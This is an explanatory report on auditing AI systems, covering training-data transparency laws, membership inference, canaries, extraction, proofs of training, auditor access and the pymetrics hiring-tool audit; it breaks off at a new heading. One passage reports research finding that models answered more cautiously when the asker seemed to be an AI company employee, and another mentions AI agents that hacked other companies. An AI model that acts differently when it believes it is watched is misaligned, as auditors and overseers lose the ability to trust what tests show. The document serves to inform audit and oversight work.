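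All six large developers have now published summaries. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) still reported none for Gemini, Claude or GPT. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the scoring method's authors work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider on the list in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since joined it. Some of the growth reflects new models, but OpenAI's dates suggest that the deadline mattered.

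Quality has improved much less. None of the summaries the lab has graded from the six large developers scores above C+ on either measure, while one from Pleias, a small developer, scores A+ on both. The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary and don't have one. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, may not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

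OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of what an auditor now gets. It was on time, dated one day before the model's release. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, without a version. The field for the most relevant domain names lists categories such as "region-specific portals" instead of domain names. OpenAI answered "other", rather than "yes" or "no", to the question of whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders.

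Outsiders can test OpenAI's claim that its crawler, GPTBot, follows the instructions in websites' robots.txt files. OpenAI publishes the crawler's IP addresses, so a website owner can forbid GPTBot from visiting and then look for those addresses in the site's logs. This tests only the crawler's current behavior and doesn't cover pages that OpenAI obtained through Common Crawl.

The Commission has started to follow up. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form. In *EU 'currently assessing'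 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) expects investigations to open soon, but into AI agents that hacked other companies, not into training data. So far, enforcement has led to many more summaries, but few are detailed.

### California's AB 2013

California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since 2022. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, summarizes the requirements in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. A developer must publish a high-level summary of its datasets that gives their sources or owners, their purpose and size, and when the developer collected and first used them. The summary must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer processed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

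California's AB 2013 does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" of training data must be, and there is no standard form for one. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that the law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state's attorney general would probably have to rely on general unfair competition law.

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted disclosures under the law. Sokhansanj calls both high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". An auditor can compare each disclosure with the law's list of items and with the same company's EU summary. To investigate further, the auditor needs specifics to look up, such as a named dataset, a date or a licence, and a more general disclosure contains fewer of these. If Sokhansanj is right, Anthropic's disclosure is therefore the slightly better starting point. The EU summaries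 don't show the same difference. The AI Accountability Lab gives OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and most of Anthropic's a C, with a D+ for usefulness in both cases.

### The arguments in xAI v. Bonta

In December 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013. Its first argument is that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. US law can treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution bars the government from taking property without compensation. xAI says information about its training data is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that publication would destroy that value. The law's coverage of models released before it existed helps xAI's case, since a company that built a model in 2022 may reasonably have expected to keep its data sources secret.

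Whether the law amounts to a taking depends on how much detail it requires. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty, so if the state accepts their disclosures, xAI would probably have to show why its own would reveal more. xAI has since published EU summaries for two Grok models, which weakens its claim, although California could still require details that the EU form does not.

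xAI's second argument is that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* precedent, the government may generally require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants the courts to limit that rule to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. It also says that the law was partly motivated by worries about bias in AI, a politically controversial subject. Sokhansanj replies that the law requires no statement about bias, and that limiting *Zauderer* so narrowly could threaten disclosure requirements in finance, the environment and public health. xAI also argues that the law is too vague.

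Supporters of the law say the public interest outweighs these objections. CAIDP argues that the choice of training data affects bias, privacy, copyright and safety, and that researchers, regulators and courts can't assess these effects without basic information about the data. It also stresses that the law doesn't require developers to publish code or model weights.

The reply to the trade-secret argument creates a problem for the supporters, though. If a very general paragraph satisfies the law, xAI doesn't have to reveal any secrets, but an auditor also learns little from it. Detailed disclosure to a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality would be more useful for verification and put real secrets at less risk, but the public would have to trust whoever saw the file.

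In March 2026 the district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and filed its opening brief in May. CAIDP expected California's response in July and a decision before the end of the year.

### Completeness, consistency and truth

An auditor can ask whether any of these documents is complete, consistent and true. A document is complete if it covers everything it should, consistent if its answers agree with each other and with other records, and true if they match what the developer actually did. Careful reading can establish completeness and consistency.

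An auditor can learn a lot by checking these documents for consistency. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI names GPTBot as its only crawler and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so GPTBot cannot have collected anything in 2013. The early pages may have come from an older archive, or the dates may refer to when the pages were written. The explanation may well be innocent, but an auditor would want to know it, because using other people's archives raises different questions about permission.

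A false document can still pass both tests. The hiring-tool vendor could fill in every row of the provenance table and make all the totals agree even if it had invented half the consent forms. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the summaries for "correctness", among other qualities, but they did so without the training data, so a high score can't establish that a summary is true. To check whether a document is true, an auditor has to compare it with evidence that predates it.

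### Tracing 100 records to their source

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor gives an auditor the full training set of 200,000 applications. The auditor picks 100 at random and traces each one to the client that supplied it, the contract that allowed its use for training, and the applicant's consent. A record fails if the contract or consent is missing, has the wrong date or doesn't cover training. A record that nobody can trace also fails, because otherwise the vendor could pass when its documents are missing.

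If a share p of the records is bad, the chance that 100 random ones are all good is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For p = 3%, that is just under 5%. If the auditor finds no failures, they can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the records are bad. For a sample of n records with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

Three per cent of 200,000 is 6,000 people, so a perfect result falls far short of proving the vendor's claim about every application. If 1% of the records were bad, a sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time. The auditor needs about 300 clean records to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure disproves the vendor's claim as stated and raises the limit for a sample of 100 to about 4.7%.

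These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the dataset. A hundred clean records support the same 3% limit for 2 billion web pages, although 3% of those would be 60 million pages. Tracing each page is also much harder without a contract.

To find records that have no contract, the auditor has to draw a sample from the training data and trace each record back to a contract. Starting with the contracts and looking for the records they cover would only confirm that licensed records are in the dataset. To check deletions, the auditor works in the opposite direction, taking a sample of people who withdrew their consent and checking that the current version of the dataset no longer contains their data.

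Random sampling can easily miss a problem confined to one small supplier. If a client supplied 400 of the 200,000 applications under a contract that doesn't allow training, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. If there are 40 clients, the auditor can read all 40 contracts and use sampling to check consent, which varies from person to person. Contacting some clients and applicants directly also helps, because a forged form looks much the same in the vendor's files as a real one.

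An auditor needs inside access to examine the training data unless the developer has published it. The findings apply only to the dataset the developer supplied or published, which may not be the one used to train the deployed model. To check whether it was, the auditor can compare the dataset's hash with one that the training software logged during training, or run technical tests on the model.

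## Tests of a trained model for its training data

The hiring-tool auditor still needs to know whether the vendor trained the deployed model on the documented applications. A newspaper may suspect that a developer trained a model on its articles, but the developer discloses nothing. In both cases, the evidence has to come from the model or from a record the developer made during training.

### How membership inference works

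Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Training makes a model slightly better at predicting the texts it learns from, so the test usually measures the model's loss on a text. The loss is low if the model gives a high probability to each word that comes next.

A low loss alone proves little, because some texts are easy to predict. A standard contract clause will have a low loss even in a model whose developer never used that contract. Stronger tests therefore compare the target model, the one under audit, with reference models that the auditor trains in the same way:

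1. The auditor trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them learn from the document and half don't.
2. The auditor records each reference model's loss on the document. Suppose it averages 2.2 in the models trained on the document and 2.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups.
3. The auditor measures the target model's loss on the same document. Suppose it is 2.25.
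4. If losses follow a bell curve, a loss of 2.25 is about 2.7 times as likely for a model trained on the document as for one that wasn't.
5. The auditor calls the document a member of the training data if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

A lower threshold catches more members but produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 of 1,000 documents, and a test detects 20% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 20 of the 100 members and 45 of the 900 non-members. Only 20 of the 65 flagged documents were in the training data, so an author who sued over one of them would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

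### Two experiments with known training data

Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so most earlier work on language models either did without them or used very small models. Tests without reference models often did no better than guessing, and nobody knew whether better tests would help. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on subsets of the web dataset C4 (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and each test used 128 reference models.

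The researchers scored the tests by AUC, the scale used earlier for medical models. Here, AUC is the chance that a test rates a random member as more likely to be training data than a random non-member. Under typical conditions, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It rose above 0.7 only in less typical conditions, such as when a small model was trained with two passes through half the data instead of one pass through all of it, which raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

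For one model, of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Half of all the candidate texts were members, so random picks would have included about 500. If only one candidate in ten had been a member, less than a quarter of the texts selected on equally strong evidence would have been members. Many individual verdicts were also close to a coin toss, and training on the same data in a different order could reverse them.

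A real auditor would rarely have such good reference models, so these scores are roughly the most that weaker tests could achieve on models like these. But the largest model tested had only 1 billion parameters, and the scores did not change steadily with size, so the results don't show how well the test would work on today's largest models.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used an even better reference. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, for which the Allen Institute for AI, its developer, has published the training data and the order in which it was used. They matched documents into 7,814 similar pairs, chose one document from each pair at random to insert, and kept the rest of the training data the same. The institute's own model served as a version trained without the inserted documents.

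For documents that the researchers inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the members. In the example of 1,000 documents, that would mean about 4 correct flags and 9 false ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source type caught 31.4%, which would raise the correct flags to about 31, still with 9 false ones. But no real auditor has a reference model this close to the target, and tests without any reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

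The evidence was much stronger for a whole collection than for a single document. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection. To reach the same chance, the test needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier published version of OLMo. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore get stronger evidence than the author of a single essay, provided it can find comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use.

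The test also worked better on papers repeated in the training data, detecting most of them at a 1% false-alarm rate once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times. But the signal fades as training continues. Documents from about the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. A negative result could therefore mean that the model processed the document only once, early on.

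### The false-alarm rate an outsider cannot measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem for an outsider. Their argument has three premises:

1. To prove that a developer used an item, the accuser must show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had not used it. This requires a known, low false-alarm rate.
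2. That rate depends on how models trained without the item behave. To measure it, the accuser needs models that are like the target except that their developer left the item out.
3. An outsider has no such models. The outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and usually couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

The outsider therefore can't state the false-alarm rate, and the developer can always reply that this model happens to predict this text well.

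Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts, such as articles published after the model's training data ends, which the developer can't have used. But newer articles mention newer events, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. On several published benchmarks, simple programs that never query the model can distinguish texts labeled as training data from texts labeled as unseen better than the membership tests do.

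Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but it covers few articles, and developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate. If the developer stopped collecting from that newspaper a year before the cutoff, the test would find nothing, even if the model had learned from all the older articles.

A third approach compares a published text with unpublished alternatives, such as drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne for her hero. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because so many Wikipedia pages mention him.

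The OLMo experiment found a similar effect. Inserting some scientific papers raised the log probability per token of other papers from the same site by 0.042. Including a particular paper raised that paper's log probability per token by only a further 0.023. An auditor who compared the two models on a single paper, without a matched partner, could easily mistake the general improvement for evidence that the model was trained on that paper.

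The third premise does not hold for OLMo, because anyone with enough computing power can follow the published recipe. But a developer that publishes its full recipe has usually published the training data too, so an auditor can search the data directly. The argument seems right for a closed commercial model, where a positive membership test gives an outsider a reason to ask for records but can't prove an accusation.

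Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: canaries, watermarks and the extraction of long passages.

### Canaries and the rank test

A canary is a random string placed in data so that traces of it in a model show the model was trained on that data. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, and hide it in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. After a developer releases a model, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

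If the developer didn't use the page, the model can't depend on which string the newspaper chose. The chosen string is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 1,000. More generally, the chance that it ranks in the top k of N strings is at most k ÷ N. The auditor needs no reference models, because this probability comes from the newspaper's random draw.

The calculation assumes that the draw was random and that nobody copied the string elsewhere. If a blogger quotes it, the model may have learned it from the blog. The newspaper also has to report every canary it tests, because if it hides 1,000 on different pages, about one should rank first by chance. Instead of relying on a single top-ranked canary, it can combine the results of several. Five independent canaries would all rank in the top 10% by chance only once in 100,000 times.

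A canary that ranks in the middle doesn't show that the developer left the page out. A filter may have removed the canary before training, or the model may have learned too little from a single appearance. The test also needs the probabilities the model gives to a supplied text, which many commercial services don't provide.

Watermarks spread the random signal through the text. The owner uses a secret key to divide words into a "green" and a "red" list, and publishes text that uses slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green words, and the owner can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One client's documents could reach that share when a company fine-tunes a model on them, but few publishers supply 5% of the training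 text for a large general model.

### Random strings already in the data

Canaries and watermarks can't help an owner who published the data without them. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that are already in many datasets, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The rules for generating these strings are public, so an auditor can generate alternatives that were equally likely to appear.

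For each real string, the researchers generated 127 alternatives and ranked all 128 by a score that combined several membership tests. If a model has not learned from the dataset, the real strings' ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. The researchers tested whether the ranks of 100 real strings per dataset departed from this pattern.

The experiments used three Pythia models and one OLMo model, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and published training data. All 31 tests on data used in training gave p-values below 0.01, and none of the seven tests on unused data did. Seven correct negatives alone are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, but the randomness of the strings is a separate reason to expect one. The method needs many strings, because for single strings the best AUC for the largest model averaged only about 0.6.

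The generated strings must have exactly the same format as the real ones. When the researchers tried alternatives with the wrong mix of upper- and lower-case letters, the test also flagged data that the developers had not used. An auditor should also prefer strings that appear only in the dataset being tested. Programmers often paste the hash of a popular file into forums, so a model could learn it from there.

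Many datasets contain few such strings. The hiring-tool vendor's applications would be suitable only if they contained something like random application numbers and the tool was a language model trained on that text. Even then, the tool would not reveal enough if it returned only a score.

### Memorised books

The third and last kind of evidence is extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

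A passage counted as extracted if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least 0.1%. This is a high threshold for a 50-token passage. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time.

Every model in the next table was trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Each figure is the share of a book that lies in passages the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

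| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it could generate almost the entire book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". Researchers had to add little besides chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

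Extraction can prove that a text was in the training data because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. Researchers checked this with books published in 2025, too late for Meta to have used them to train the Llama models. For one of these books, a novel, the probability of producing any passage other than the copyright notice and popular quotations was more than a trillion times below the threshold for extraction.

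But an auditor who extracts nothing from a book has not shown that it was absent from the training data. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table, and each reproduced less than 0.4% of it. The amount extracted also depends on the auditor's methods, such as prompt length. The researchers extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

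Extraction can also miss items that membership inference identifies. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 members among their top-scoring texts with meaningful probability. Even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A successful extraction proves that the model learned the passage, but not where the developer got it. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those parts were famous quotations that appear in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An auditor should therefore look for passages that websites don't quote.

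Standards of evidence matter here because people cite this research in lawsuits. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could match a short phrase by rearranging words from the prompt.

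Cooper says the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and that researchers should run the same procedure on books published after training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* lacks that control, but it does include models fine-tuned on invented stories, one of which still scored 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction, so the criticism applies to the headline percentages rather than to the claim that the models had memorised some text.

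### Proofs of training

A developer can give stronger evidence than any outside test by proving what it did during training. It first publishes commitments to its dataset and starting weights. A commitment is a short code, similar to a hash, that fixes the data without revealing it. Each training update then calculates new weights from the current weights and a batch of data. At the end, the developer commits to the final weights, and a verifier checks that training on the committed data produces them.

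The verifier could do this by repeating the training, but that is expensive and requires access to the data. The developer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that the calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The OLMo stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 updates. At that speed, proving them one after another would take about eight months, and a language model of OLMo's size would probably take longer per update.

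Some methods save time by proving less of the training. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. They report 17 to 31 seconds per update, and their commitment includes the data's sources and licences. Their proof starts from a public model and doesn't cover how that model's developer trained it.

In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs the dataset, and the developer proves that the model is linked to that dataset without proving each training update.

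In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. The method doesn't prove how the model was trained. For the operations they measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use the method to check a fairness gap without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't tailor the model to the test. The auditor could also ask for the model's loss on a document suspected of being in the training data, but that would be membership inference again, with the same unknown false-alarm rate.

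### Signed records and random replays

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that checks a sample of the updates instead of proving them all. During training, a program on the developer's machines adds a signed entry to a record for each update. The entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data batch. Each entry depends on the previous one, so the developer can't change the record later without detection. The program also picks about 1% of the updates at random, runs them again, and checks that the declared data produces the recorded result.

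Liu and Sharma tested this on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests of training across several processors, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

A complete record can also show that the developer did not use an item, which none of the outside tests can do. If the entries form an unbroken chain from the starting weights to the final ones, and no batch contains the item, the model did not learn from it. For full protection, the verifier needs access to the training data as well as the model. If the developer publishes only the weights, Liu and Sharma claim protection against undeclared data, but not against a developer that falsely says it withheld an item.

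The random replays are more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a developer that uses undeclared data in 300 updates has about a 95% chance of getting caught, while one that uses it in a single update has about a 1% chance. Those odds may be acceptable to an auditor looking for large-scale use of pirated books, but they give little assurance that the developer didn't train on one person's medical record.

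The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma state this assumption, and an auditor who doubts it should give the record less weight. The developer must also start recording before training begins, so the method can't be used on existing models. The auditor then has to confirm that the deployed model is the one in the record, which is hard through a service that returns only answers.

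An exclusion check covers only the exact text checked. If a newspaper article is absent from every batch, the batches may still contain a copy with a few changed words or a summary that another model wrote.

For the hiring tool, a sound record would show that the vendor trained the model on the same 200,000 applications it gave the auditor, but not that the vendor obtained them lawfully. Namazi and colleagues make a similar point about proofs of training in general, which can confirm that a calculation was correct without showing that the data came from an approved source. A commitment to a stolen dataset is mathematically as valid as a commitment to a licensed one, so the auditor still has to trace the applications to contracts and consent forms.

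## Audits with access to code, internal records and staff

Inside access means access to some or all of a system's code, weights, training data, logs, internal documents and staff. An auditor needs it to trace the hiring tool's 200,000 applications to contracts and consent forms. The auditor could also use it to find out whether the vendor's software really checks each new model for bias, and who can change the cut-off. Researchers disagree about how much inside access an audit needs.

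### The dispute over query access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much. One reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A hiring tool that handles thousands of ordinary applications sensibly may still reject every application that contains some unusual phrase. Queries also test the whole product at once, so the auditor can't examine the model separately from any filter the vendor has added. A vendor that knows the test cases can correct its answers to those and leave the fault in place. Even when the auditor finds a fault, the answers alone give few clues to its cause.

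An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' political views. An auditor with only query access can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with the weights can also record the model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing a text) and train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, so the model can't adapt to them.

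The hiring-tool auditor could do the same with applicants' sex. If the classifier fails to guess it, that is reassuring only if the classifier is capable. A correct guess shows that the model has the information, but not that the information affects the score. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect. Access to the weights also speeds up the search for rare failures, because the auditor can calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most instead of relying on trial and error.

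Cen and Alur regard query access as the minimum an auditor needs, but they also think it has advantages of its own. A test that uses only inputs and outputs still works after the vendor redesigns its model, and a regulator can apply the same test to every vendor. It costs less than an inspection, so the auditor can repeat it often, and it exposes fewer trade secrets. They compare it with testing a company's human recruiters, who could behave better while the auditor was watching, whereas an AI system, in their view, is certain to respond to an auditor's queries as it would to anyone else's.

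A provider can give auditors different answers from real users, a problem that the protocol by Godinot and colleagues is meant to address. A model can also adapt its answers to who seems to be asking, without any instruction from its provider. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that the research lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to be an AI company's employee.

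The other objection to wider access is the risk of leaks. Cen and Alur point out that more access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk. An auditor could run analyses through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or develop tests on a mock model and dataset for the developer to run on the real ones. An auditor could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality clauses already bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may leak more than auditors would, since rivals keep recruiting them. They concede that nobody has yet designed a remote interface that is flexible, complete and secure.

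Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries can't establish a developer's intentions, its working practices or the reason for a particular decision. Casper and colleagues want the level of access to rise with the level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think an auditor often doesn't need access to the whole development process. They give the example of New York's Local Law 144, where the auditor wants selection rates and may need only queries and knowledge of who applies. That seems right, but knowledge of who applies comes from decision records, which an outsider with only query access doesn't have.

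Each position also serves the interests of some of its supporters. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Several of Casper's co-authors work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. The definition of an audit is also disputed. In *Opening AI’s black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the recent book *Auditing AI*, says that an audit investigates a system "without direct access to the internals", a definition that would exclude all the inspections described below.

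### What each kind of access can answer

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular question than in general. For the hiring tool, each kind of access would help with the vendor's three claims as follows:

| Access | Bias | Accuracy over time | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether a different name changes the score | Whether the model's answers have changed | Mostly weak hints |
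| Decision records and outcome labels | How often the tool selects real men and women | Input drift and concept drift | Almost nothing |
| Code | Whether a fairness check exists and whether anyone can bypass it | How the vendor retrains and monitors the model | Which filters the vendor applied |
| Weights | Whether the model registers an applicant's sex | An exact comparison of two versions on the same cases | More precise membership tests, with the same unknown false-alarm rate |
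| Training data | Which groups are missing, and who was hired in the past | A baseline for measuring input drift | What the dataset contains |
| Internal documents and staff | Why the cut-off is 70, and what the vendor already knew | Whether anyone acted on alarms | Contracts and consent forms |

Some of this access is useful mainly because it improves other tests. Cen and Alur describe a hiring tool that first sorts applicants into job categories and then scores each category with a different algorithm. An auditor who didn't know this might test one algorithm thoroughly and never reach the others. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group labelled the training examples will know which biases to look for. An auditor who has the results of the vendor's own tests can concentrate on what the vendor didn't test. If the vendor says it has fixed a problem,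 the auditor can compare the old and new weights on the cases that used to go wrong.

### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

The best-documented inside audit of a hiring tool examined pymetrics, a company whose games employers used to screen applicants. Pymetrics paid four researchers at Northeastern University to conduct the audit in summer 2020, and the results appeared in 2021. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues say they believe it may have been the first published fairness audit in which a private company cooperated with outside investigators.

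The audit tested pymetrics's narrow claim that every model it deployed had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 by sex and by race, with the cut-off at either the 50th or the 70th percentile of scores. The company trained each model on game data from a client's best employees and other players, then tested it on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with each demographic group equally represented. It searched for the combination of game measurements that gave the most accurate and least biased model. If no model passed, it deployed none.

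The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with notes and results. One was the blank template that staff filled in for each new client. The other seven came from completed projects whose models had gone into use. Five were a random sample from the previous six months, and pymetrics chose a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness testing. Only the seventh came with the data used to build and test the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched a data scientist train, test and deploy a model to check that the notebooks matched what the company did.

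The code was consistent in six of the seven completed notebooks and correctly calculated the impact ratio for two sexes and five racial groups. The seventh was heavily customised for a client, and the auditors made no claims about customised models. The auditors read the code for all seven models but had the data to recalculate the ratios for only one. Bommasani and colleagues later summarised the audit less precisely, as finding that pymetrics had constrained all seven models to avoid adverse impact.

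The auditors also confirmed that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They then tested whether a client that wanted a biased model could get one by supplying false data about its employees, for example by having one person play the games 50 times under different names. Every route through the code led to the fairness test. With the false data, the software either failed to produce a model that passed or produced a fair one.

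However, a pymetrics data scientist could upload a model without running the fairness test, because the system that received the model did not repeat the test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, since a biased model could get through only if two people colluded or both were careless. An outsider with only query access could not have discovered either the weakness or the safeguard.

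The auditors' most detailed test concerned missing data. When a player skipped a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some racial groups had more gaps than others, and men and women differed on 19 or 30 of the 64 game measurements, depending on the statistical test. Using the median could have distorted the fairness test. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps and recalculated the ratios, and the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

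The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed with the company in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they said was outside their expertise as computer scientists. They also did not check the annual tests that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

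### How the auditors protected their independence

The company, pymetrics, paid Northeastern University through a grant rather than paying the researchers directly. It had paid in full before it saw any findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The contract allowed the auditors to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned or why they needed help or more data.

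Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has published the contract, work plan and budget, along with an agreement not to work for a competitor of pymetrics, which was a condition of access. The agreement protected the company's secrets and removed one way an auditor could profit from what he had seen.

Parts of the arrangement still favoured the company. It chose the sample of notebooks and set up the virtual machine on which the auditors did all their analysis. The auditors assumed good faith, and the live demonstration gave them some reason to. A stricter auditor would have asked for a list of every project and drawn the sample independently. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although according to the paper they did not alter the methods or results. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without pymetrics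 co-authors, but they note in it that they removed the section on model training at the company's request. A less detailed version appears in the joint paper.

The auditors considered working for free, which would have made the audit look more independent. They decided against it because few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective, and because graduate students would have had to work without pay. Instead, the company paid in advance through a university, which is about as good as a company-funded arrangement can get.

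### How a correct fairness check can coexist with adverse impact

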